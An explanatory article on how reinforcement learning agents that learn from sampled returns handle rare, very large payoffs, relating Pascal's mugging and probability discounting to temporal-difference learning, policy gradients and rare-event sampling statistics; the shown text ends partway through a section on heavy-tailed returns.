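# How reinforcement learning from sampled returns handles rare, enormous rewards

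## Learning from sampled returns, and what a Pascalian offer is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot controller or a language model, and the reward is a number its designers assign to what happens. The agent usually aims for the highest average reward. A rare outcome affects that average in proportion to its size, so an outcome that occurs once in a million tries can determine which action is best if it is large enough. But the agent has to estimate the average from the outcomes it meets in training, and researchers disagree about how this affects its treatment of very rare, very large payoffs. Philosophers discuss such payoffs in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which an agent that computes its averages correctly gives its wallet to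 a stranger who makes an absurd promise of an enormous reward.

### States, actions and returns

Most work in reinforcement learning starts from a formal model called the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of how developers apply reinforcement learning to language models, lists the model's parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function. At each step the agent observes its current situation, the state s, and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, written π. In modern systems the policy is often a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action.

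What the agent should care about is the sum of rewards over a whole run, and this sum is the return. Rewards further off usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward. In a task without an end, discounting also keeps the sum finite, but only if the individual rewards are bounded.

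The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward, which is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action in a state is likewise the expected return after taking that action. The agent does not know these values, so it learns value estimates, which can be far from the true values.

Murphy points out that choosing the policy with the highest expected return is an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, the standard rule for rational choice under risk. So in theory, a reinforcement learner and the victim of Pascal's mugging pursue the same kind of goal, but they arrive at the expected value differently.

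### Two ways to learn from draws

One family of methods learns values and derives the behaviour from them. The simplest version lets a run finish, adds up the return G, and moves the estimate for each state visited part of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [G − V(s)]

η is the step size, also called the learning rate. If η is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, V(s) is the average of the returns so far. A constant η gives more weight to recent returns than to older ones.

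Waiting for the end of a run can be slow, and a return that sums many random rewards varies a good deal from one run to the next. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step instead. It uses the reward that has just arrived and lets the agent's own estimate for the next state stand in for all the rewards still to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the estimate for the present state is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and its estimate for the next state is 6. Without discounting, the target is 1 + 6 = 7 and the error in the brackets is 2. A step size of 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.2. This rule lets the agent update sooner, but it makes one estimate depend on another. If a task ends after a single action, the value of the next state counts as zero, and both rules simply move the estimate a little towards the reward. An agent with an estimate for each action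 can then take the action with the highest estimate, usually with an occasional random choice so that it keeps trying the others.

The other family adjusts the policy directly. A policy gradient method changes the parameters θ of the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, runs the policy once and then applies

θ ← θ + η Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

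where the sum goes over the steps of the run and Gₖ is the return from step k onward. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the action at step k more likely. The return decides how far they move, and a negative return reverses the direction.

A policy with two actions and one parameter shows the scale of the effect. The probability of action A is 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50 per cent at θ = 0. The agent takes A and the return is 2. The gradient of the log-probability of A is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the parameter rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of A rises to about 52.5 per cent. If the return had been 20, the same draw would have raised the probability to about 73 per cent.

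Updates based on raw returns are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, most often the value estimate for the state. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected. With a baseline of 1.5, a return of 2 makes the action more likely and a return of 1 makes it less likely, although both returns are positive. Subtracting the baseline reduces the variance of the updates without changing their average direction. Many systems combine both families by using a temporal-difference estimate as the baseline for a policy gradient.

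### Where the probabilities went

In none of these update rules is there a place to enter a probability for an outcome. An agent with a full model of its environment can compute the expected reward of an action outright:

R(s, a) = Σᵣ r · p(r | s, a)

The expected reward is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability. If the model is known and small enough, dynamic programming extends this calculation to long sequences of actions and finds the best policy before the agent acts. Murphy reserves "planning" for methods that have such a model and "learning" for methods that have only samples from the environment.

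When an agent learns from samples, the frequency of an outcome takes the place of its probability p. An outcome with a probability of one in ten appears in about a tenth of the draws, and so in about a tenth of the updates. With enough draws, this gives the same result as weighting the outcome by p. Temporal-difference learning with a separate table entry for every state converges to the correct values under suitable conditions. Q-learning, a variant that estimates the values of the best actions, also converges if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink properly. But any real training run is finite and may end before a rare payoff has appeared even once.

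A statement of the odds has no direct effect on such a learner either. If the words "one chance in a million" appeared on the screen that the agent observes, they would be part of the state, but the update would still depend on the rewards that followed. Pascal's mugging is a problem for an agent that multiplies the stated probability by the stated payoff and acts on the product, whether or not it has ever seen the payoff occur.

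### Pascal's mugging

The name comes from the blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), which imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, that is 7,625,597,484,987 layers high, and the stranger's number has one more arrow.

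Yudkowsky argued that the threat poses a problem even though it is almost certainly empty. He considered an AI that assigns probabilities by a version of Solomonoff induction, a formal scheme in which a hypothesis is more probable the shorter the computer program that expresses it. A very short program can name a very large number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal fraction with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has letters, followed by a 1, still gives roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

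Paying might also cause the deaths, but that possibility cancels the chance of preventing them only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. If the AI's calculation leaves even a tiny difference between them, that difference times 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else in the world. Yudkowsky did not think the AI should pay, but admitted that he could not say what was wrong with the reasoning.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and added numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he will do so at one in a thousand and declines. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal reasonably answers that he considers a promise of 20,000 livres much less likely to be kept than a promise of 100. The mugger then claims magical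 powers and offers happy days of life instead. Pascal places no upper limit on the value of such days, and considers 2,000 of them exactly twice as good as 1,000. He gives one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will keep any promise he makes, "however extravagantly generous". The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion.

10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

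Less the one day given up, the expected gain is 99, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

An expected-value maximiser accepts an offer whenever p × U is greater than c, where p is the probability it gives to the promise, U is the utility on offer and c is the utility it would give up by accepting. Once the agent has stated a p above zero, the mugger only needs to name a U larger than c/p. If the agent's utility is unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good an outcome can be for it, it has no basis for rejecting any such U as too large. A threat works the same way, with U as the loss that paying would avert. All of these quantities are finite, which is why LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* entry describes the case as a finite analogue of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for belief in God based on an infinite reward in heaven.

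Pascal's mistake, if it was one, was to give the same probability to every promise the mugger might make. The online essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers what happens if p falls as U rises. If p falls more slowly than U grows, the mugger can always win by promising more. If p falls at least as fast, an agent that refuses a small offer will also refuse a large one. The economist Robin Hanson argued that p should fall because hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of 20 quadrillion people, so the chance of being that person should be correspondingly small. The essay objects that, by the same reasoning, humanity's chance of doing anything about global warming, which will affect everyone still to be born, would start out at one in hundreds of billions or less.

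A ceiling on utility also stops the mugger. If no outcome can be worth more than 20 billion, then at Pascal's odds no promise is worth more than 0.000002. But it is hard to decide where to set the ceiling, and an agent that reached it would have no reason to do anything more. An even cruder fix is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a counterexample in which a man ignores chances of one in twenty or less. He rolls a twenty-sided die, winning a penny on 1 to 19 and paying a ruinous sum on a 20. His rule treats losing as impossible, so he keeps playing and soon loses everything he owns.

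A Pascalian offer is a promise or threat of vast size and tiny probability whose expected value outweighs every ordinary option. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry, people misuse the term "Pascal's mugging" by applying it to high stakes whatever their probability, when it also requires a very small probability. The offer need not involve magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) built a version on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

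### The jackpot and the disaster

Two simple decision problems put this in a form that an agent can learn from sampled returns. In each, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a risky action. Each problem lasts a single step, so the return is just the reward.

| Example | Sure option | Risky option, nearly always | Risky option, once in a million | Expected value of risky option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
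| Jackpot | 1 | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Disaster | 1 | 1.1 | −10,000,000 | about −8.9 |

In the jackpot example, the rare payoff contributes 10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10 to the gamble's expected value, and the other outcomes contribute nothing. In the disaster example, the rare loss contributes −10, and the usual reward of 1.1 raises the total to about −8.9. An agent that knows these odds and maximises expected value takes the gamble in the jackpot example and keeps the sure reward in the disaster example.

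Removing the second-to-last column reverses both choices. The gamble now returns 0 and the dangerous action returns 1.1, each compared with a sure 1. Anyone who rounds one in a million down to zero will therefore refuse the mugger's offer but take the dangerous action and risk disaster, much like the man with the die.

The numbers in the two examples are mild compared with those in the thought experiment. A one in a million chance is ten billion times as likely as the one in 10 quadrillion chance Pascal gave his mugger's story of being true. The environment also fixes the odds in the examples, and the agent can face the same choice repeatedly, whereas Pascal meets his mugger once and his odds are only his own opinion.

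## Three answers: resistant, blind, or a matter of design

In most training runs of moderate length, an agent that learns only from sampled returns never encounters a one-in-a-million outcome. It therefore tends to refuse the gamble in the jackpot example and to take the dangerous action in the disaster example. People who accept this still disagree about whether it is good. Three answers came up in an online discussion that seems to date from around the end of 2011.

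### The exchange on LessWrong

The discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, under the post *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* The post grew out of an argument between Louie Helm and Holden Karnofsky, apparently the one under Louie's (2011) fundraising appeal for the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation. Karnofsky argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The post went further and proposed discounting the conclusions of expected-utility reasoning whenever they call for extraordinary actions, even if this meant drawing "a lot of arbitrary lines".

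One commenter thought that a machine sceptical of Pascal's wager should be no harder to build than one sceptical of any other unsupported offer. Another replied that the spoken offer only dramatises the problem, and asked for a version of Karnofsky's maxim precise enough to program into an AI. The best candidate so far, Bayesian reasoning with a prior similar to Solomonoff's, fails on this case. The first commenter answered that "vanilla reinforcement learning", meaning reinforcement learning without special additions, "should handle this OK", because agents that do not investigate extraordinary claims "will be exploited and suffer", and an ordinary learner would notice this.

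One objector replied, "Would these agents also learn to pick up pennies in front of steam rollers?" The objector saw paying the mugger as an extreme case of leaving the pennies on the road, since both give up a small sum to avoid an unlikely catastrophe. The difficulty is where to draw the line between them. The response was that this depends on the agent's utility function, and that specifying the function would settle where the line is, if there is one.

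Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment or a calculation, and the commenter who recommended reinforcement learning admitted having no source code to show. But each of the three remarks can be restated as a definite claim about agents that learn from samples.

### Resistance

Suppose an agent starts with a value estimate of 0 both for paying a mugger and for refusing. It pays 5 and receives nothing. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for paying falls to −0.5, while its estimate for refusing stays at 0. From then on it refuses, except for occasional random payments, each of which moves the estimate for paying closer to −5. Raising the promise from ten days of happy life to 10¹⁸ doesn't help the mugger, because the agent never receives either reward. This agent only needs to lose its money a few times to become resistant, whereas a Bayesian agent needs a prior that makes large promises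 sufficiently incredible, and it is hard to say what that prior should be.

A comment elsewhere in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* gives a related reason for optimism. An agent with limited computing power cannot predict everything well. It would learn from rewards which wrong predictions are harmful, such as the ones that get it mugged, and so where to focus its effort.

This argument assumes that such offers occur in training and are false. If the agent never met a mugger in training, it never sampled the loss from paying one, and its response will depend on what it learned in other situations, which could have taught it to pay. For example, the training environment might be full of traders who take 1 and hand back 10 nine times out of ten. Paying them gains the agent 8 on average, so it learns to pay people who make promises, and a neural network may well generalize this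 to a stranger who promises far more.

Training the agent to ignore all promises would not help either. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that what people say is often excellent evidence. The commenter gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a friend was roasting a turkey, but would give more than 90 per cent after a phone call inviting them to dinner. An agent therefore needs to see both honest and dishonest offers in training, with some observable feature that distinguishes them.

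The assumption that the offers are false matters because a true offer with a rare payoff usually produces the same data as a false one. If the agent tries the gamble in the jackpot example 100,000 times, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never wins. Its record is then identical to that of an agent whose gamble has no jackpot. Both agents learn to refuse, which is right for the second but loses the first an average of 9 per refusal. The mechanism that protects a learner from the mugger therefore also makes it turn down real opportunities.

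### Blindness

The steamroller objection is the same point applied to losses. In the disaster example, an agent that chooses the sure reward gives up the extra 0.1 that the dangerous action usually yields, in order to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000,000. A mugger who demanded 0.1 could present the agent with the same odds and stakes. Anyone who wants the agent to refuse the mugger but avoid the steamroller needs some other difference between the two cases. The obvious difference is evidence, since steamrollers do crush people and nobody has seen a mugger use powers from outside the Matrix, but an agent that has sampled neither catastrophe lacks that evidence.

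Missing a disaster also tends to be worse than missing a jackpot. An agent that ignores the jackpot keeps its sure reward. In the disaster example, training moves the agent towards the dangerous action, since nearly every sample of it returns 0.1 more than the alternative. Developers may then use the trained policy far more often than they tested it. If the agent trains on 100,000 tries without a disaster and its copies then take the dangerous action ten million times, they gain about 1,000,000 in extra reward but cause ten disasters on average, which together lose 100,000,000. Outside a simulator, the first disaster may also destroy the agent before it can learn from it.

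Designers can warn the agent in advance only about dangers they foresee. In the abstract of *Learning to be Cautious*, listed on the *AI Trust & Safety Research* page of Amii, a Canadian AI institute, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues write that nobody can anticipate every situation an autonomous system may face, or which behaviour would best avoid a bad outcome. They say current approaches usually build task-specific safety information or cautious behaviours into the system, which they consider error-prone. They want an agent that instead discovers for itself when and how to be cautious.

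Blindness is also a matter of degree. An event with a one-in-a-million chance per try will happen around a hundred times in a hundred million simulated tries. At the odds Pascal gave his mugger, one in 10 quadrillion, the same number of tries would have about one chance in a hundred million of producing even a single payoff. So an agent could train long enough to learn to avoid this steamroller and still ignore the mugger. This doesn't show whether a given agent gets enough training to learn to avoid the dangers that matter.

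### The objective and the data

The third view is that an agent's response to rare, enormous rewards depends on its design, and that the other two views generalise from one kind of agent. Reinforcement learning does not have to maximise an average, and different objectives lead to different choices even when the agent knows the odds exactly.

| What an agent that knows the odds maximises | Jackpot example | Disaster example |
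|---|---|---|
| Average return | Gamble | Sure reward |
| Average utility, with no outcome counting for more than 1,000 either way | Sure reward | Dangerous action |
| Median return | Sure reward | Dangerous action |
| Worst possible return | Sure reward | Sure reward |

A commenter in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* argued for a limit on utility like the one in the second row. The commenter reasoned that the utility function is already complicated and poorly understood, so it is a better place for a repair than the comparatively simple rules of reasoning and evidence. With a limit of 1,000, the jackpot gamble is worth 0.001 and the dangerous action about 1.099, so the agent refuses the gamble but takes the dangerous action. An agent that maximises its median return makes the same choices, because a one-in-a-million event has no effect on the median, whatever its size.

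Only the agent in the bottom row both refuses the gamble and avoids the disaster. But an agent that considers only worst cases pays anyone who threatens it with a loss it considers possible, however unlikely. Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes threats, could therefore exploit it easily, although Bostrom's, who makes promises, could not.

The choices in the table also depend on the true odds, but a learner has only its samples. If none of them contains the disaster, the average, median and worst return of the dangerous action are all 1.1, and the limit of 1,000 never applies. All four objectives then recommend the dangerous action. In the jackpot example, if the jackpot never appears, all four recommend the sure reward. So the reply that everything depends on the utility function was at best half right. The designers must also decide what the agent encounters in training, and can, for instance,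 simulate a disaster more often than it would really occur. This makes the design view more plausible, but it also brings back the problem of disasters nobody thought to simulate.

### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton gave the name Nicolausian discounting to the rule that ruined the man with the twenty-sided die. He named it after Nicolaus I Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714 as a solution to what became known as the St. Petersburg paradox.

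The paradox concerns a game in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The chance of each prize halves as the prize doubles, so every possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected value:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. If the player ignores every chance below one in a million, only the first 19 terms remain, and the game is worth 19.

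A learner that plays the game repeatedly arrives at a similar figure without any such rule. Its average prize is typically around 10 after a thousand plays and around 20 after a million. After N plays, the average is roughly log₂ N. A discounter who ignores every chance smaller than 1/N gets about the same figure, so a learner with N samples in effect has a threshold of about 1/N.

Monton's discounter chooses a threshold and can defend it, whereas the learner's threshold is a side effect of how long it trains. If a company trains the same agent ten times longer, the threshold falls to a tenth of what it was, although nobody has changed their mind about which risks are worth considering. The threshold can also differ between one agent's actions. If the agent tried an action only a thousand times in a run of a million steps, the threshold for that action is nearer one in a thousand, unless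 experience with other actions carries over.

Sampling also differs from discounting near the threshold. An event with a probability of 1/N has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in N tries, so two runs of the same program can end with opposite policies. When a rarer event appears, the learner gives it too much weight. If the jackpot comes up once in 100,000 tries, the average for the gamble jumps to 100, ten times the correct value. A discounter would still value the gamble at zero. Averaged over many runs, the learner's estimate is correct, because the few runs that greatly overestimate the gamble balance the many that value it at zero, but a developer who trains the agent once gets only one of those estimates.

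### Which objections to thresholds apply to a learner

The philosophical objections to discounting concern a rule that someone might follow deliberately. A learner does not follow that rule, so each objection has to be checked against what the learner does.

Isaacs argued in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) that ignoring low probabilities leads to accepting arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. The man with the die accumulated such a risk through repetition. A discounter's answer also depends on how it groups its choices. In the disaster example, a discounter with a threshold slightly above one in a million accepts each use of the dangerous action separately, but would refuse ten million uses considered as one decision.

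This objection applies fully to a learner whenever people use a policy for longer than they trained it. During training, repetition helps the learner, because the same tries that add to the risk of a disaster also make it more likely that the data will include one. Once learning stops, further tries add risk without teaching the agent anything.

Another objection, from a comment in the LessWrong thread, is that a single large event can be split into many events that each have a tiny chance. If a one-in-ten loss could happen in a million slightly different, equally likely ways, each has a probability of one in ten million, and a discounter that considers them separately ignores the whole danger. A learner that averages returns does not have this problem, because losses make up about a tenth of its samples however they are divided. The problem can return if the danger is spread over many states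 and the agent keeps a separate estimate for each, since it may then have too few samples in any one of them. Sharing what it learns between similar states, as neural networks do, makes this less likely.

Kosonen's *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) raises a subtler problem. Discounting violates independence, the principle that a preference between two options should stay the same when the chance of getting either one is reduced by the same factor. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million. It prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000, worth 10 on average, to a sure 1. Then a lottery is added, and the agent has only a one-in-10,000 chance of getting whichever option it chose. Before the lottery, the large prize has a one-in-ten-million chance, which the agent treats as zero, so it now prefers the sure 1. A trader can charge it a tiny fee to switch to the sure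 1 before the lottery and a second fee to switch back if it wins, which leaves the agent with what it started with, minus the fees.

A learner can avoid this reversal if it builds its estimate for the situation before the lottery from its estimates for the situation after it, as temporal-difference learning does. Both estimates then use the same observed frequency for the large prize, so the preference stays the same. In effect, such a learner maximises expected value exactly, treating the frequencies in its data as if they were the true probabilities. If it learns the whole lottery as a single action from a separate set of tries, it may never see the large prize in those tries, and the reversal can reappear. More samples would remove this reversal but not the discounter's, which is part of its rule.

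*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem also arises without discounting. Consider a series of trades, each of which multiplies a prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning it by a thousandth of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after about 13,800 of them the chance has fallen below one in a million. An agent that accepts every trade ends up with almost no chance of winning an unimaginably large prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. An agent that stops somewhere turns down an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, which they call timid. The only other option is to prefer each new gamble to the last but not the final gamble to the first, in which case the agent's preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

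Discounters are timid at their threshold. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate always ranks actions consistently, since its estimates are ordinary numbers. However, it is timid about payoffs it has never sampled and can be reckless about one it has sampled by luck, such as the jackpot that appears once in 100,000 tries. This doesn't refute the learner, because Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has some such defect, but which defect the learner has depends partly on the samples it happens to draw.

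### Where the three views part

The three views disagree mostly about facts. The case for resistance depends on the mugger's payoff staying out of the samples, and on an agent that has learned to refuse ordinary swindlers also refusing extraordinary ones. That case weakens if a single lucky payoff can overturn a policy, which depends on how far one large reward moves the estimates and whether the software shrinks it first. It also matters whether an agent that has mostly lost on a gamble keeps trying it often enough to win.

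The case for blindness is strongest if no smaller accidents or near misses come before real disasters, and if the caution an agent learns from one danger does not carry over to another. The design view requires both an objective that gives weight to rare losses and data about those losses. Developers who supply the data through simulation have to get both the events and their frequencies roughly right.

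All three views also imply predictions about offers made in words, where the disagreement may depend on something other than sampling. A language model can read the mugger's odds and multiply them by the promised payoff, even though no such payoff occurred in its training. Whether it acts on the result depends on what its training taught it to pursue, which isn't necessarily reward.

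## How sampled estimates treat a payoff that is almost never seen

The arguments for resistance and for blindness both assume that a rare payoff stays out of the samples. We can calculate how often that happens in the jackpot example if we assume the agent takes the gamble on every try. This assumption gives the agent the best chance of finding the payoff, because a real agent may stop taking a gamble that keeps losing.

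### Tries, misses and averages

If the payoff has probability p on each independent try, the chance that N tries all miss it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

The product Np is the number of payoffs the agent can expect to see. For 100,000 tries at the jackpot, Np is 0.1, which gives the 90 per cent chance of never winning mentioned earlier. That chance is still 37 per cent after a million tries, and falls to 5 per cent after about three million. The size of the payoff doesn't affect these chances, so a jackpot of ten trillion would be missing from the samples as often as one of ten million.

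The sample average depends on the size of the jackpot. Suppose each try has a probability p of one in a million of yielding 10,000,000 and otherwise yields nothing. If K of N tries hit the jackpot, the sample average is 10,000,000 × K/N. The expected value of K is Np, so the expected sample average is 10 for any N.

| Tries | Chance of no jackpot | Sample average after exactly one jackpot | Standard deviation of the sample average |
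|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 100 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The median of the sample average is zero until about 693,000 tries, when the chance of never having seen the payoff falls to one half. If many copies of the agent train separately for less time than that, most will estimate the gamble's value as zero. After a million tries, 37 per cent of the copies have an average of 0, another 37 per cent have 10, 18 per cent have 20, and 8 per cent have 30 or more. The relative error of the average is 1/√(Np), where N is the number of tries and p is the chance of the payoff on each try. An error of 10 per cent therefore requires an Np of 100, which takes 100 million tries.

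Choosing correctly takes far fewer tries. A single jackpot keeps the average above the sure reward of 1 for the first ten million tries, so about three million tries give the agent a 95 per cent chance of preferring the gamble. In the disaster example, one disaster in N tries lowers the average from 1.1 to 1.1 − 10,000,000/N, which stays below 1 until N reaches 100 million. An agent that keeps a true average therefore learns to avoid the action after sampling only one disaster.

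Until the agent sees a disaster, its record rules out little. After N tries without one, a probability of up to about 3/N is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level. After 100,000 such tries, the true rate could be as high as one in 33,000, and a loss of 10,000,000 at that rate would reduce the average payoff by about 300 per try. The agent's value estimate is still 1.1, because it is a single average and doesn't reflect this range.

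### Constant step sizes

Many learners don't keep a true average but update with a constant step size. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and the estimate for the gamble is 0 when the jackpot arrives. The estimate jumps to 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000, which is ten thousand times the correct value. Every reward of 0 that follows then removes 1 per cent of it. After n further tries the estimate is

100,000 × 0.99ⁿ

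It halves every 69 tries and falls below 1 after about 1,150, while the next jackpot is on average a million tries away.

Over a very long run, the estimate still averages 10, because each jackpot adds 100,000 + 99,000 + 98,010 + … = 10,000,000 to the sum of the estimates, and there is one jackpot per million tries. But the estimate exceeds 1 only about 0.1 per cent of the time. If training stopped at a random moment, the agent would almost always prefer the sure reward, and would occasionally value the gamble at thousands of times its worth.

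The same learner's estimate soon recovers from a disaster if the learner keeps sampling the dangerous action. The estimate drops from 1.1 to about −100,000, but after roughly 1,375 harmless tries it is above 1 again. An agent that avoids the action after the disaster doesn't get those harmless tries, so its estimate stays low. With a smaller step size, each outcome affects the estimate for longer. To keep the estimate for the jackpot gamble within about 10 per cent of 10, the step size would have to be about 0.00000002, and the learner would then need tens of millions of tries to respond to any change in its environment.

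### Policy gradients

A policy gradient method stores its experience in the policy itself. Suppose the policy with two actions and one parameter θ starts at 50 per cent for each action, and the method uses no baseline. Before multiplication by the step size, each draw of the sure reward pushes θ by 0.5 towards the sure option, a losing gamble leaves θ unchanged, and a jackpot pushes it 5,000,000 towards the gamble. The average push is 2.25 towards the gamble, which is the correct direction, but only one draw in two million pushes θ that way, while half of all draws push it towards the sure option.

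If the jackpot arrives and the software doesn't limit the size of the update, a step size of 0.1 moves θ by 500,000. The probability of choosing the sure option is then effectively zero, so the agent gambles from then on. A sampled disaster would fix the policy on the sure option in the same way. One extreme reward therefore changes this learner's behavior permanently, whereas its effect on the constant-step learner fades in about a thousand tries, even though both methods are standard and are given the same rewards.

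Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, proved a general limit on such updates. They pick any direction in the space of parameters and define the signal-to-noise ratio of one sample as the size of the mean update in that direction, divided by the square root of the mean squared update. Suppose the reward is zero except when some event of probability ε occurs. The mean update is then ε times its mean given the event. The denominator shrinks more slowly, since it is √ε times the corresponding quantity given the event. What remains is

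signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √ε

For a one-in-a-million event, the ratio is at most 0.001. Song and colleagues infer that, when rewards are 0 or 1, finding even the sign of the gradient in a given direction takes on the order of 1/ε samples, and more if the answer has to be very reliable.

The lemma assumes the samples come from a fixed policy, which is roughly true early in training. It also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but the ratio doesn't depend on their scale, since multiplying every reward by ten million multiplies the numerator and denominator equally. With the sure reward of 1 included, the ratio for the policy above is about 0.0006. A mugger who promises more therefore makes the average update larger but no easier to detect.

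*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves that when rewards have a fixed ceiling, the gradient shrinks to zero as the chance of any positive reward does. In a Pascalian offer, by contrast, the payoff can grow as fast as its probability falls, so the true gradient can remain large while a sampled estimate of it is nearly always useless.

Developers of language models often use a policy gradient method called GRPO, which draws a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the group's average. According to *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), a group without a success produces almost no update, and a group with only one produces a very noisy update, because everything the model learns about success comes from a single example. Clipping can make the update smaller, but it cannot add successes to the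 group. With groups of 64 answers, a one-in-a-million success would turn up about once in 15,600 groups.

### Rare events at the end of a path

Some one-in-a-million events are chains of ordinary ones, such as twenty fair coin flips all landing heads, which happens about once in 1,049,000 games. If the agent learns only whether it won the whole game, the chain is as hard to learn from as a single event with the same probability. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) covers tasks of n independent steps, each with a probability p of success, where the reward comes only if every step succeeds. For these tasks, the paper gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to p^(n/2), which is about 0.001 for twenty coin flips.

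Temporal-difference learning can use the intermediate steps of a game. Suppose an agent observes 1,000 flips at each of the twenty stages, or 20,000 flips in all. It can estimate the chance of heads at each stage to within about 3 per cent, and the chance of winning the whole game, which is the product of those twenty chances, to within about 14 per cent. An agent that averages the results of complete games needs about 50 wins to reach the same accuracy, which takes more than 50 million games.

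Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, showed when this advantage holds. They studied least-squares temporal-difference learning, which solves for the values that fit all the observed transitions together. In their test problems, a walker moves between neighbouring positions on a line and tends to linger in the middle and at both ends. One task is to estimate the chance that it reaches the far end before the near one, which can shrink exponentially as the number of positions grows. Across lines of 20, 40 and 80 positions, the relative error variance grew exponentially for plain averaging, but more slowly than the cube of the number of positions for the least-squares method.

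The proof of this cubic limit requires three conditions:

- The observed transitions must start from every state reasonably often, including the states near the rare event.
- Steps whose probability does not shrink as the problem grows must connect the states.
- Long jumps between distant states must be very unlikely.

The first condition is hard to meet. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting points from the positions where the walker naturally spends its time, the error again grew exponentially, and with 80 positions the method usually gave no estimate. In the coin game, an agent that always starts from the first flip reaches the twentieth about once in 524,000 games.

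Cheng and Weare's analysis is limited to a table of values for a fixed policy, so it does not cover neural networks or changing policies. They also point out that ordinary temporal-difference learning, which updates after each step, still converges very slowly when the event is rare, even though the least-squares method could find the answer from the same data.

Their result weakens the case that a learner will be blind to rare accidents when recognisable states come before them. A car usually skids or drifts out of its lane before it crashes, and a learner with plenty of data from such moments could value them correctly even if it had seen few crashes that began in normal driving. The result doesn't help with the jackpot and disaster examples, in which a single step leads to the outcome and temporal-difference learning reduces to averaging. The mugger's promise also gives the agent no intermediate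 states to learn from.

Designers sometimes add small rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) cautions that this may not solve the problem, because the added rewards are mostly small and the large one remains just as rare.

### Heavy tails

In the jackpot example, the largest possible reward is 10,000,000, so an agent that samples long enough will eventually estimate the average accurately. Longer sampling may not be enough when returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are frequent and large enough to dominate the average. *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (Kern and Wedrich, 2013) explains that the ordinary law of large numbers cannot be used to set a fair entry fee for that game, because its expected value is infinite.

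The mathematician William Feller proved the rule that the average prize after n plays is roughly log₂ n. In terms of the total winnings Sₙ, *Paul Lévy, strong approximation and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2016) gives his result as

Sₙ / (n log₂ n) → 1 in probability

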